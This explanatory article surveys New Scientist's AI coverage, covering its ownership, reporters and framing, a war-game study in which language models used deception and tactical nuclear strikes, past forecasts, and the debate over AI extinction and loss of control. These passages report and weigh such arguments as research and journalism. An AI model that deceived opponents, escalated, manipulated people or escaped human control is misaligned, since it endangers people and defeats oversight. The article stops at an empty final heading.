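# New Scientist's coverage of AI capabilities and risk

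## The magazine, its AI reporters and the kinds of article it prints

New Scientist is a British weekly magazine that reports on science and technology for general readers. Tom Margerison, Max Raison and Nicholas Harrison founded it in 1956, and the first issue went on sale on 22 November for one shilling. They meant it for "all those interested in scientific discovery and its social consequences". The magazine still used that phrase about itself decades later, in its entry on a longevity website, Live Forever Club's *New Scientist*. Artificial intelligence fits both parts of that description because it is a field of research whose effects on society people argue about.

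The magazine is based in London, has offices in the United States and Australia, and publishes weekly editions in all three countries. A separate organisation produces a monthly Dutch edition, which consists mostly of translated articles. New Scientist's website dates from 1996. The magazine also offers newsletters, podcasts, courses and events, including New Scientist Live, a yearly science festival in London that began in 2016.

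### Readers, owners and advertisers

Average circulation in 2025 was 176,292 an issue, according to ABC's *New Scientist* (2026), a certificate from the body that audits British magazine sales. About a third of that was print. *New Scientist launches new advertising platform targeting B2B audience* (Brooker, 2026), an article in the trade paper Press Gazette, reported weekly print sales of 59,294, down 8 per cent in a year, and 116,152 digital subscribers. Of those subscribers, 42,059 came through services such as Apple News+, which offer many titles for one fee, so a reader may seldom open New Scientist.

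The figure for 2023 was 126,724, so the magazine appears to have grown by more than a third in two years. Some of that growth may come from a change in counting, because ABC introduced new reporting standards with its 2025 figures, according to The Media Leader's *Consumer ABCs 2025*, and the old and new totals do not compare well. The weekly email newsletter has a larger total than the magazine, at 282,508 according to ABC's *New Scientist Weekly*. Much of the website is behind a paywall, so many people know a New Scientist story only by its headline and the line or two beneath it.

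The Reed Group, a large publisher, acquired New Scientist in 1970. Reed later became Reed Elsevier and then RELX, which also publishes many scientific journals. In April 2017 RELX sold the magazine to Kingston Acquisitions, a group that Sir Bernard Gray, Louise Rogers and Matthew O'Sullivan had set up to buy it. In March 2021 the magazine changed hands again, when Daily Mail and General Trust (DMGT), which owns the Daily Mail, paid £70 million for it. The new owner promised that New Scientist would stay editorially independent, with no job cuts and no pooling of articles with its other titles. Later that year it announced that New Scientist and the i newspaper would go into a new division, Harmsworth Media, separate from the Mail.

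That division still exists, but the company structure above it has changed. In June 2026 DMGT moved the free newspaper Metro into Harmsworth Media and gave the Mail titles a separate division. Ponsford (2026), in *DMG Media becomes Daily Mail with Vere Harmsworth as exec chairman*, reported that both divisions now belong to one company, Associated Newspapers, whose board Lord Rothermere chairs. Rothermere also owns the group. Because the magazine and the Mail have the same owner, the magazine's independence from the Mail depends mainly on the promise made in 2021 and on the habits of the people who run the two divisions.

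A newer commercial interest bears more directly on AI. In September 2026 the magazine opened New Scientist Business, which sells advertising, commissioned research, events and branded content to science and technology companies. Brooker lists AI and quantum computing among the fields it serves. Edward Glanville, the editorial director, told Brooker that a publication readers already know could help to close a gap in trust around emerging technologies. This creates a difficulty, because some of the companies that might pay for that help also make claims that the magazine's reporters have to test. The difficulty is not wholly new, since an older division, Co-Lab, was already producing sponsored content. Neither arrangement is evidence that an advertiser has ever altered an article, and New Scientist Business opened too late to have affected most of the magazine's AI coverage to date.

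### Who writes about AI

Catherine de Lange has edited the magazine since December 2023, when she succeeded Emily Wilson. According to Talking Biz News, a site that follows business journalists, she had been head of features and, before that, held posts in biomedical, environment and coronavirus coverage. The site also reported that Chelsea Whyte, previously senior news editor, became US editor in New York.

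Two staff reporters stand out in the AI coverage. Alex Wilkins covers physics and technology and is particularly interested in AI, quantum computing and astronomy. As of February 2025 he also wrote a bimonthly column on trends in AI research. Live Forever Club's profile *Alex Wilkins* lists a physics degree from King's College London and a master's in digital journalism, and mentions that he hosts panels at the magazine's Emerging Technologies Summit. Matthew Sparkes is a technology reporter with two computer science degrees from the University of East Anglia, according to Live Forever Club's *Matthew Sparkes*. Both also cover subjects other than AI. In February 2025 Wilkins reported on the odds that an asteroid would hit the Earth, and in November 2025 Sparkes wrote about engineers who had turned a mosquito's mouthpart into a 3D printing nozzle.

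Jeremy Hsu, who trained in the history of science and science journalism, joined as a technology reporter in June 2022, according to The Org's *Jeremy Hsu*, an undated profile that gives no end date for the job. Jacob Aron, who also covers AI, has worked as an editor. A staff list on Issuu from Emily Wilson's time as editor (2018 to 2023) lists him as one of three editors on the news desk under the news editor, Penny Sarchet. He also writes for the culture pages, where he wrote a games column in 2024 and later reviewed a book that predicts human extinction by AI.

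Freelances do a good share of the magazine's AI reporting, including some of the most conspicuous. London Freelance's *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?* describes Chris Stokel-Walker as a freelance journalist. He obtained a British minister's ChatGPT records for the magazine through a freedom of information request, a legal demand that a public body release recorded information it holds. He has also written news reports and analysis. Freelances sell to several outlets and don't help decide the magazine's editorial line, so his articles are weak evidence of New Scientist's institutional view of AI, however many it prints.

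### Whose opinion is it?

The same goes, to varying degrees, for everything else in the magazine except the leader, an unsigned editorial that states the magazine's own view. A news report covers events or research findings under a reporter's name, usually with comments from outsiders. A feature is longer and has room to explain a field or follow an argument through several people's work; the cover story is normally a feature. Signed comment and book reviews each give one writer's opinion, although readers can easily mistake a reviewer's verdict for the magazine's because no opposing review appears beside it. Since May 2019, comment, columns, reviews and readers' letters have shared a "Views" section between the news and the features.

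An issue from the summer of 2026 shows the differences. Its contents list in the library app Libby has three pieces that touch on genetic engineering or synthetic biology. The leader argues that synthetic biology has not cracked artificial life but is getting closer. In the news pages, Michael Le Page reports on a prototype cell that can partly copy itself, which the summary calls arguably the greatest feat of bioengineering yet. In a signed comment, Le Page argues that people should start using genetic technology to wipe out harmful pests. Anyone citing "New Scientist's view" of the cell would have to use the leader's more cautious judgement rather than the more enthusiastic one in the news. It would also be wrong to cite the comment as evidence that the magazine supports exterminating mosquitoes, even though a regular reporter wrote it. AI appears in the same issue in a news report by Sparkes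 on philosophers joining AI companies and in a list of recommended documentaries.

Pieces labelled "Analysis" run among the news but make an argument. A 2024 issue carried one by Stokel-Walker headlined "Super AI is still sci-fi", according to the contents listed by the library supplier OverDrive. It has a byline and a thesis, so it counts as comment when we ask whose opinion it expresses.

### From research paper to headline

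Even a straight news report involves choices about what to stress, whom to quote and what to compare a thing to. These choices, known as framing, influence how readers understand the facts. A February 2026 report by Stokel-Walker shows where reporters make them, because many other outlets picked it up and worded the same result differently.

The research came from Kenneth Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), scholars had long theorised about how AI would behave in a nuclear crisis but lacked data on decisions that AI systems had actually made. Payne made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play against one another. All three are large language models, AI systems that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots run on models of this kind. Each model played the leader of a state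 in a confrontation over a border, scarce resources or the survival of its regime. At each turn it picked an action from an "escalation ladder" that ran from surrender and diplomatic protest up to full strategic nuclear war. The models played 21 games over 329 turns and produced some 780,000 words of reasoning, according to TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*.

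The subtitle of Payne's paper says that frontier models "exhibit sophisticated reasoning in simulated nuclear crises". The abstract opens with the models' deception, their skill at reasoning about what an opponent believes, and their capacity to reflect on their own thinking. New Scientist's headline, *AIs can't stop recommending nuclear strikes in war game simulations*, focuses instead on the strikes the models recommended. A forum post with the same title places the abstract directly beneath the headline.

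"Recommending" is a slightly odd word here, because the models were playing heads of state. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) describes them as opposing leaders who made the decisions themselves. Recommending a strike is an adviser's job, and a defence ministry might really give an AI system that role, so the word makes the game sound closer to real use than its design was.

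According to the line beneath the headline, which Ben's Bites' *A study finds GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 3 Flash deployed* reproduces, the models opted for nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of cases. A "case" here is a whole game. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one of the two players used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind for use against military targets, at least once. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model chose to use one. In principle, 20 such choices among 329 turns, or about 6 per cent, would produce the same figure, though the real share must be higher because Axios reported that every model used these weapons repeatedly. The summary line also omits the word "tactical". Strategic strikes, the kind that destroy cities, happened only three times, a detail included in the headline of Borecraft's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*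 (2026).

The report's opening sentence contrasts the models with humans, who have reservations about nuclear weapons that the models seemed to lack. Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations* quotes that sentence. Payne also made the comparison, telling reporters that the nuclear taboo seems weaker for machines than for people. But models played both sides of every game, so the evidence about humans has to come from history and other research.

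Other organisations shifted the emphasis again. The university's own announcement, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the 95 per cent figure to threats of nuclear strikes, which are much milder than their use. The count of 20 games in 21 supports New Scientist's stronger wording. OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026) went furthest. It is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, with a machine-written summary and a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. A reader would gather from its title that the games regularly ended in all-out nuclear war, which they did not. By comparison, New Scientist's version holds up fairly well, because its figure is right and the three models did what the headline broadly implies. But a reader who saw only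 the headline would not learn the result that Payne chose to put in his title.

### Two kinds of doubt

Payne's title makes a claim about ability, the magazine's headline raises a worry about danger, and a person can doubt either one alone. Capability scepticism is doubt that AI systems can do, or will soon do, what people claim they can. Risk scepticism is doubt that AI threatens human survival. A capability sceptic would ask whether a model in the war games that writes fluent sentences about its opponent's beliefs is reasoning about those beliefs at all. A risk sceptic could accept that the reasoning was excellent and reply that governments keep people in charge of real launches.

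Doubts about AI's ability can make some dangers look worse. TechSpot reported unintended escalation in 86 per cent of the games, and a muddled adviser would be frightening in a nuclear crisis. That kind of harm differs from existential risk from AI, which usually means the risk that building advanced AI kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Arguments for existential risk generally concern superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

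This is where people most often confuse the two doubts. A common argument for risk scepticism is that nobody need fear superintelligence because it is a fantasy or centuries away. That argument depends on its forecast, so each unexpected advance weakens it. Other risk sceptics expect very capable machines but think that people will be able to control them, or that the machines will have no reason to do harm. An advance in capability does not by itself refute these sceptics. Some people also think today's chatbots are overrated but still fear what a later system might do.

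Judging by its headline, Stokel-Walker's "Super AI is still sci-fi" is sceptical about AI's capabilities, and the word "still" limits the claim to 2024. The summary beneath also criticises people who believe that the latest models are sentient, which is a separate issue, since a machine could outperform everyone at everything and feel nothing. Neither the headline nor the summary rules out that a superintelligence would be dangerous if somebody built one. Doubts about capability are also easier to test than doubts about risk. If a writer says that AI cannot do something, a later system may do it and show that the writer was wrong, or at least wrong about how long it would take. A forecast that AI will not kill everyone cannot be proved wrong while anyone is still alive.

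## What New Scientist has said AI can do, and how it turned out

New Scientist is about as old as AI research. Its first issue went on sale a few months after the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, for which John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence". The magazine has published claims about thinking machines for some seventy years, and many of them can be compared with what happened.

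### Thinking machines in the early magazine

Natale and Ballatore (2020), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, examined the first two decades of those claims alongside articles in Scientific American. They screened every issue of New Scientist from 1956 to 1975 and found about 600 articles on AI and related subjects, such as cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. They found another 1,240 through Scientific American's index. They then picked about 100 highly relevant articles from each magazine and read them closely for recurring themes.

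The researchers did not try to establish which claims were accurate. They use "myth" to mean a story that circulates widely and influences what people do, whether or not it is true, and they wanted to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. They also do not report how many articles fit each theme. The study is good evidence of how people wrote about AI in the magazine, but it offers little evidence of how often those writers were right.

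Natale and Ballatore found that leading researchers themselves made bold claims about what computers could do, in articles they wrote for the two magazines. C. Dianne Martin had instead argued in 1993 that journalists exaggerated what early computers could do and that computer scientists tried to correct them.

Both kinds of writer described what machines did in words borrowed from other fields, especially words for human and animal life. In 1971 New Scientist ran an item headed "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling". The robot could gain information about objects by touching them, and the headline was a play on "feeling" in the sense of emotion. A 1975 article considered what computers could learn from children.

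Writers also tended to move quickly from what AI could not yet do to what it soon would. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh University, conceded in New Scientist in 1972 that no single technique would transform computer chess, but suggested that a good way of representing chess knowledge could have great consequences. In a less restrained item from 1960, an unnamed writer defined cancer as an error in a control system and suggested on that basis that AI might help find a cure.

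The remaining theme is controversy. Critics appeared in both magazines even in the optimistic 1960s. In New Scientist, a 1974 article by H. Voysey was among those that doubted, mainly on technical grounds, that a computer could match the human mind, and a 1975 article by Voysey raised the effects of automation on workers. According to *Imagining the thinking machine*, such criticism helped to sustain the myth because each dispute won AI more attention. It compares this to parapsychology, where believers and debunkers keep each other active. This part of the argument is the hardest to test. People argue about most unfinished research, and if praise and criticism both sustain the myth, it is difficult to see what could have weakened it.

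### Fast progress or thin evidence

Both sides of that dispute still appear in the magazine. One side thinks machines are advancing quickly towards general ability. The best argument for this is that the same kind of system keeps improving at many tasks at once, and later systems have often passed limits that critics had named. The research group METR measures progress by how long human programmers take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a newsletter article that argues for this side, gives the figure as nine seconds for GPT-3, released in 2020, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025.

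Sceptics argue that the claims go beyond the evidence. They can accept all of METR's figures and still point out that companies choose which results to announce, outsiders often can't check them, and a good test score may not carry over to real work. Obsolete itself mentions a METR experiment in which AI tools may have slowed programmers down while the programmers thought the tools were helping.

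Sceptics got a good example from mathematics in 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs the website that had listed the problems as open, which meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes Bloom calling the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation".

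A handful of dated judgements can show which side did better on particular occasions, but they cannot give an error rate for the magazine, because the articles that people still discuss years later are mostly those that made a striking claim. The nearest thing to a systematic measure comes from *A Quantitative Approach to Estimating Bias, Favouritism and Distortion in Scientific Journalism*, in which Koushik and Zenil (2025) used software to score the emotional tone of headlines from 2014 to 2024. They found New Scientist's and Quanta's headlines more positive than Wired's. But they covered all of science, not just AI, and tone is a poor guide to accuracy. A gloomy headline, such as the one about AIs that "can't stop recommending nuclear strikes", can overstate a result as easily as a cheerful one.

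The kind of mistake also matters. A false statement of fact was wrong when it appeared, but a failed forecast may have been reasonable at the time, and an overstated headline may sit above an accurate article.

### Forecasts for 1984

In 1964 New Scientist ran a series called "The World in 1984", in which specialists described what they expected twenty years later. Penguin published the whole series as a two-volume paperback, *The world in 1984* (1965). Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a draughts program that improved with experience, wrote one of the articles on computing, "The Banishment of Paper-Work".

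Samuel expected computers to be 100 to 1,000 times faster, about a hundredth of the size and much cheaper. People would have their own small computers, which would also connect them to large central stores of information. They could watch any film ever made, for a fee, and book libraries in the more advanced countries would have closed, except for a few kept as museums. Gizmodo's *This IBM Scientist Predicted Netflix Before The Internet Even Existed* reprints that passage and says Samuel was a bit optimistic about the timing. He also predicted that two basic AI problems would have been solved, so that computers would learn from their experience and people could converse with them. Telephones would translate between languages with only a slight delay.

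Samuel (1983) assessed his own forecast a year before it fell due, in a conference talk titled *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*. He found that he had been about right on speed and size. He still thought learning and conversation were the two most important problems, but he had been "completely wrong" to think that twenty years would be enough to solve them. His AI predictions were nearly as far from coming true as when he made them.

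The forecast looks better now than it did then. ChatGPT, which learned from text and can converse about almost anything, came out in late 2022, some 38 years after Samuel's date. He had also told the 1983 conference that people would not get far in talking to machines until researchers treated the problem as one of learning, which is roughly what happened. A sceptic of the original article was right if they doubted the date, but wrong if they doubted that the forecast would ever come true.

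Another contributor to the series, W. Glanville, wrote that within twenty years a single computer would "without doubt" control traffic in the busier parts of cities. Natale and Ballatore quote this as an example of confidence about the future but don't say whether it came true. If Glanville meant traffic signals, it largely did, since several cities had put theirs under central computer control before 1984. Controlling traffic signals is a much narrower task than conversation. The magazine's editors commissioned the series, but neither forecast was the magazine's own.

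"Computer vs grand masters", an unsigned news item from 1973, was more cautious. It reported that a conference in Britain had shown that a computer able to beat an international chess master was still a long way off. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, first won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. Kasparov was much stronger than an ordinary international master, and weaker players had already lost to machines, so the wait was shorter than 23 years. The item still holds up well, particularly compared with some AI researchers' predictions at the time.

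### A language of its own

In 2016 New Scientist reported that the AI behind Google Translate had invented its own language. TechCrunch also wrote that the system had developed an internal language, and Slashdot shared that story under the title *Google's AI Translation Tool Creates Its Own Secret Language*. Google had announced the work on 22 November in a blog post by Schuster, Johnson and Thorat (2016), *Zero-Shot Translation with Google’s Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*.

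Google supported more than 100 languages, so using a separate model for every pair would in theory have required some 10,000 models. To avoid this, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained one model on many pairs at once. They didn't change the model's design, but added a marker at the start of each sentence to show the target language. A model trained on Portuguese to English and on English to Spanish could then produce reasonable translations from Portuguese to Spanish, although it had never seen an example of that pair.

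To find out how, the researchers made pictures of the numbers inside the model as it worked. They saw early evidence of an "interlingua", a representation of meaning shared between languages. The idea was already old in machine translation, and in the abstract they describe the finding only as a hint.

The headline claim went well beyond the paper. A shared pattern of numbers has no words or grammar, and nobody communicates with it. Later research also suggests that the languages only partly shared a representation. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) added an explicit interlingua to a translation model and tested the model on language pairs it had not trained on, including French to Russian and Chinese to Spanish. The model did significantly better on these pairs than a single shared model of the kind Google had used. Adding an interlingua would have helped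 less if the shared model had already learned a complete common representation.

This case comes closest to an error of fact. Like the story about the robot with "real feeling", it used a word for a human trait to describe a modest technical result, which made the result sound like a change in what machines are. The result was real, however, and it is the sort of unplanned ability that believers in fast progress point to.

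### More errors, smaller gains

In May 2025 the magazine reported that AI hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, were getting worse and were here to stay. The New York Times also reported that month that they were getting worse, in a story that The Star reprinted as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). The story opened with a customer-support bot for Cursor, a programming tool. The bot had told customers that they could no longer use Cursor on more than one computer, and some cancelled their accounts before learning that no such rule existed.

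The main statistic behind the claim was that o3, a new OpenAI model, hallucinated 33 per cent of the time on a test of questions about public figures, according to Newser's *A Big Problem for AI* (2025). That was about twice the rate of o1, the company's previous reasoning model. These results support "getting worse" for those models on that test, but they can't establish a trend for AI as a whole, and the next model could hallucinate less. "Here to stay" is a forecast with no date, and it would be wrong only if models stopped making things up altogether. AI models have continued to make mistakes, including more advanced ones. When OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, some of the papers later needed correction or withdrawal, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

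When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Alex Wilkins, one of New Scientist's two main AI reporters, wrote an article headlined "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". He reported that on many benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

Obsolete asked him which benchmarks he meant, and he gave two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent and GPT-4 86 per cent, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, the three models scored 0, 67 and 93.4 per cent. His statement was accurate for both, but neither test could have shown otherwise, because GPT-4's scores left too little room for another gain of the same size. On MMLU, for example, a model that starts from 86 per cent can't gain another 42 points.

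Harder tests, however, showed large gains. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8 per cent and GPT-5 solved 65 per cent. The length of task that models could complete, as measured by METR, rose about 33-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about 27-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Obsolete took this as a sign of a relative slowdown, but the second interval was also shorter, at 29 months against 34. Task length doubled about every 6.7 months in the first interval and every 6.1 months in the second, so progress on this measure had slightly quickened. Epoch AI, a research group, also found dramatic gains for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the benchmarks people cared about at the time.

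Newport made a serious argument for Wilkins's side in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved because companies made models bigger and trained them on more text, Newport pointed out, but this had begun to bring diminishing returns. Companies had turned to refining finished models for particular kinds of task, which produced narrower improvements. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* agreed that GPT-5 was no great leap but disputed that this showed diminishing returns from scale. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much computing power in its initial training as the one before, but GPT-5 had not, so its modest gains couldn't show what another increase of that size would do.

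The slowdown did not happen. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* recounts how it became clear from the middle of May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. The New Scientist article's facts were sound and its headline was hedged with "suggest", but its judgement about where AI was heading proved wrong within nine months.

### Mathematics in 2026

The change began with another Erdős problem, which asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. In 1946 Erdős proposed that a grid-like arrangement gives close to the most pairs possible, and that this maximum grows only barely faster than the number of points. It would be n raised to a power that shrinks towards 1 as n grows. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

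In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. According to The Decoder, Princeton mathematician Will Sawin put the gain at about one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, which corresponds to a power of about 1.014. The conjecture ruled out any lasting gain, even one this small. The exact maximum is still unknown, because the best upper limit, from 1984, is a good deal higher.

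This time the claim was well supported. Outside mathematicians, including Bloom, who had rebuked OpenAI the year before, checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reported that Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, called the result a milestone in AI mathematics. The result was also relevant to the argument about general ability, because OpenAI had used a general-purpose model not specially trained for mathematics.

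Wilkins covered the aftermath for New Scientist and interviewed Bloom, who had worked with Sawin and others to settle another Erdős question, the sum-product conjecture, using similar techniques. Bloom told him that this was a surprise after so much thought about the problem, and that people try harder once they know something might be possible. The remarks, which Smithsonian magazine quotes, are about what human mathematicians did with the machine's idea, which was a sensible thing to ask about. Sawin thought that people could have come up with the machine's idea but hadn't. Nothing since has undermined the result Wilkins was reporting on.

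Sceptics now objected to how little OpenAI had disclosed rather than to the mathematics. The company published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning and a proof that mathematicians had rewritten, but did not release the original output. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing costs. Ochigame also signed a declaration in June warning against headlines about results that had not been through the usual academic checks.

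On 6 October OpenAI released more than 350 further findings at once. The Straits Times reported that mathematicians were divided between excitement and alarm. The alarm was about peer review, research culture and the value of graduate study, concerns that largely depend on AI being able to do the work.

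## The argument over human extinction in its pages

The mathematicians in 2026 were alarmed about AI taking over their work. People who warn of human extinction worry that the same growth in ability could continue until no one can stop the machines. New Scientist has published writers who take those warnings seriously and writers who reject them. The clearest examples are a signed comment from 2023 and a book review from 2025, neither of which represents the magazine's own position.

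### Krueger's comment

*Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (Krueger, 2023) opens with a White House press conference in the spring of 2023, where a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI. The press secretary couldn't help laughing. David Krueger, who had worked in AI research for ten years, answered that the worry was not crazy and wanted to explain why so many of his colleagues disagreed. The print edition ran the piece in an AI special report under the title *Facing AI extinction*.

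His explanation was mostly cultural and historical. By 2012 several waves of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they managed to replicate human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks instead, such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, AI researchers themselves often didn't know the arguments.

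A later survey gives him some support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on that scale.) This doesn't show that the arguments are right, because people who already worry about extinction are more likely to read about it, and an expert can know an argument well and still reject it.

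Krueger himself argued that humans used their intelligence to outcompete other species for resources, driving many of them extinct, and that AI systems could do the same to us. They could also displace people economically, and politically by manipulating them. He also answered the objection that people would stay in charge because AI is only a tool. Many people, he argued, might switch on a system that had a 99 per cent chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1 per cent chance of escaping control and killing everyone. If 69 people independently did so, the chance that at least one system would escape would be about a half.

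None of this depends on extinction being likely. Krueger asked for a robust public discussion, and the line beneath the headline included the concession that existential risk is more speculative than problems such as biased AI.

### The book and its reviewer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claimed a great deal more in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They mean the title literally, and their argument goes roughly like this:

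1. Companies don't design modern AI systems line by line. They use a process called gradient descent, which adjusts trillions of numbers until the outputs are useful, and India's World's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises the authors' conclusion that nobody understands what happens inside.
2. Training of this kind can leave a system with aims that its makers never chose. The book compares it to evolution, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who use contraception.
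3. A system that is smarter than humans at everything would have options that nobody had foreseen, so controls that worked on weaker systems would fail.
4. Such a system would use the world for its own aims, people would not survive this, and they would have no second attempt at getting it right.

The first step is the least controversial. The evolution analogy in the second step shows that a process can produce creatures with aims other than the ones it selected for. But engineers, unlike evolution, can inspect and retrain what they produce, at least to some extent. The argument then holds only if the unchosen aims are fatal, not merely odd, and every attempt at correction fails.

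Jacob Aron reviewed the book for New Scientist that month under the headline that AI isn't going to kill us all. He found it very readable and its argument compelling but fatally flawed, and he thought effort would be better spent on established problems such as climate change. The headline went further than that verdict, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Refuting Yudkowsky and Soares also doesn't refute Krueger, whose argument needed only the risk to be too large to ignore.

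Other reviewers also found gaps in the book. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of examples that don't quite make sense and premises the authors never fully explain. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the case a "daisy chain of thought experiments" and asked for extraordinary evidence to match an extraordinary claim. Krueger had anticipated that demand two years earlier, pointing out that no safe experiment could establish for certain whether an AI system would kill everyone. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants proof before acting, but it also weakens the book's case, because without such an experiment it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that everyone dies.

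Another common objection is that Yudkowsky has been wrong before. He once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Currier, 2025) quotes at some length the Guardian's review, which answered this objection by saying that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Yudkowsky and his co-author reply that people have often played down real dangers, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl.

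An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) gives the standard answer to Aron's point about priorities, that all other efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Its author, one of the researchers behind the idea that AI could disempower people gradually, thought extinction could be more likely than not. Anyone who accepts that estimate will find the answer convincing. Aron evidently didn't accept it, and if extinction is unlikely enough, climate change is the higher priority. The disagreement about priorities is therefore mostly about how likely extinction is.

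The blog post *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* takes a position between Aron's and the book's. It puts the odds of anyone dying low but expects serious problems that deserve serious global cooperation. A New Scientist article headlined "Forget rampant killer robots" argued that the real danger of AI is less visible than a robot uprising. This is a good objection to films, but neither Krueger's argument nor the book's relies on robots. The economic and political displacement Krueger describes could also be hard to see while it was happening.

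### Five per cent

In January 2024 New Scientist ran the headline "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". The figure came from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. They emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied.

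According to the text that OODA Loop reproduces, almost 58 per cent of the researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome. In the survey, 57.8 per cent gave a chance of *at least* 5 per cent, and many of them gave much more. Respondents also had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Grace and colleagues asked three other, more direct questions about extinction, each to a different random group. All three covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is broader than the extinction in the headline.

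| Cause of the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The headline's 5 per cent is a real median, but the means are much higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. The words "say scientists" made a wide spread of guesses sound like something close to an agreed finding. The answers are also a little incoherent. Extinction through losing control of AI is only one kind of extinction AI could cause, so it can't be more probable than all kinds together, yet its median was twice as high. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

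Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. That is a good objection to the 58 per cent figure, but it has less force against the numbers in the table, because those questions made no such assumption and their medians were no lower.

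A low response rate could have skewed the results if worried researchers were more likely to answer. To avoid this, Grace and colleagues described the survey only vaguely in their invitations, and their checks found no large effect. Self-selected groups can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of 40 to 60 per cent to a similar question.

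New Scientist's article was more measured than its headline. Katja Grace told the magazine that researchers' general belief that the risk isn't tiny was much more telling than the exact percentage. Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University said that such surveys have a poor track record and cited a 2012 study in which experts' AI predictions were no better than the public's. Grace's reading seems right. The survey is decent evidence that many AI researchers did not consider extinction absurd, but weak evidence of how likely it is.

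Forecasters give somewhat lower estimates. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average estimate of the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). These forecasts exclude disempowerment and anything after 2100, so they don't necessarily contradict the researchers' estimates.

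### What the war games add

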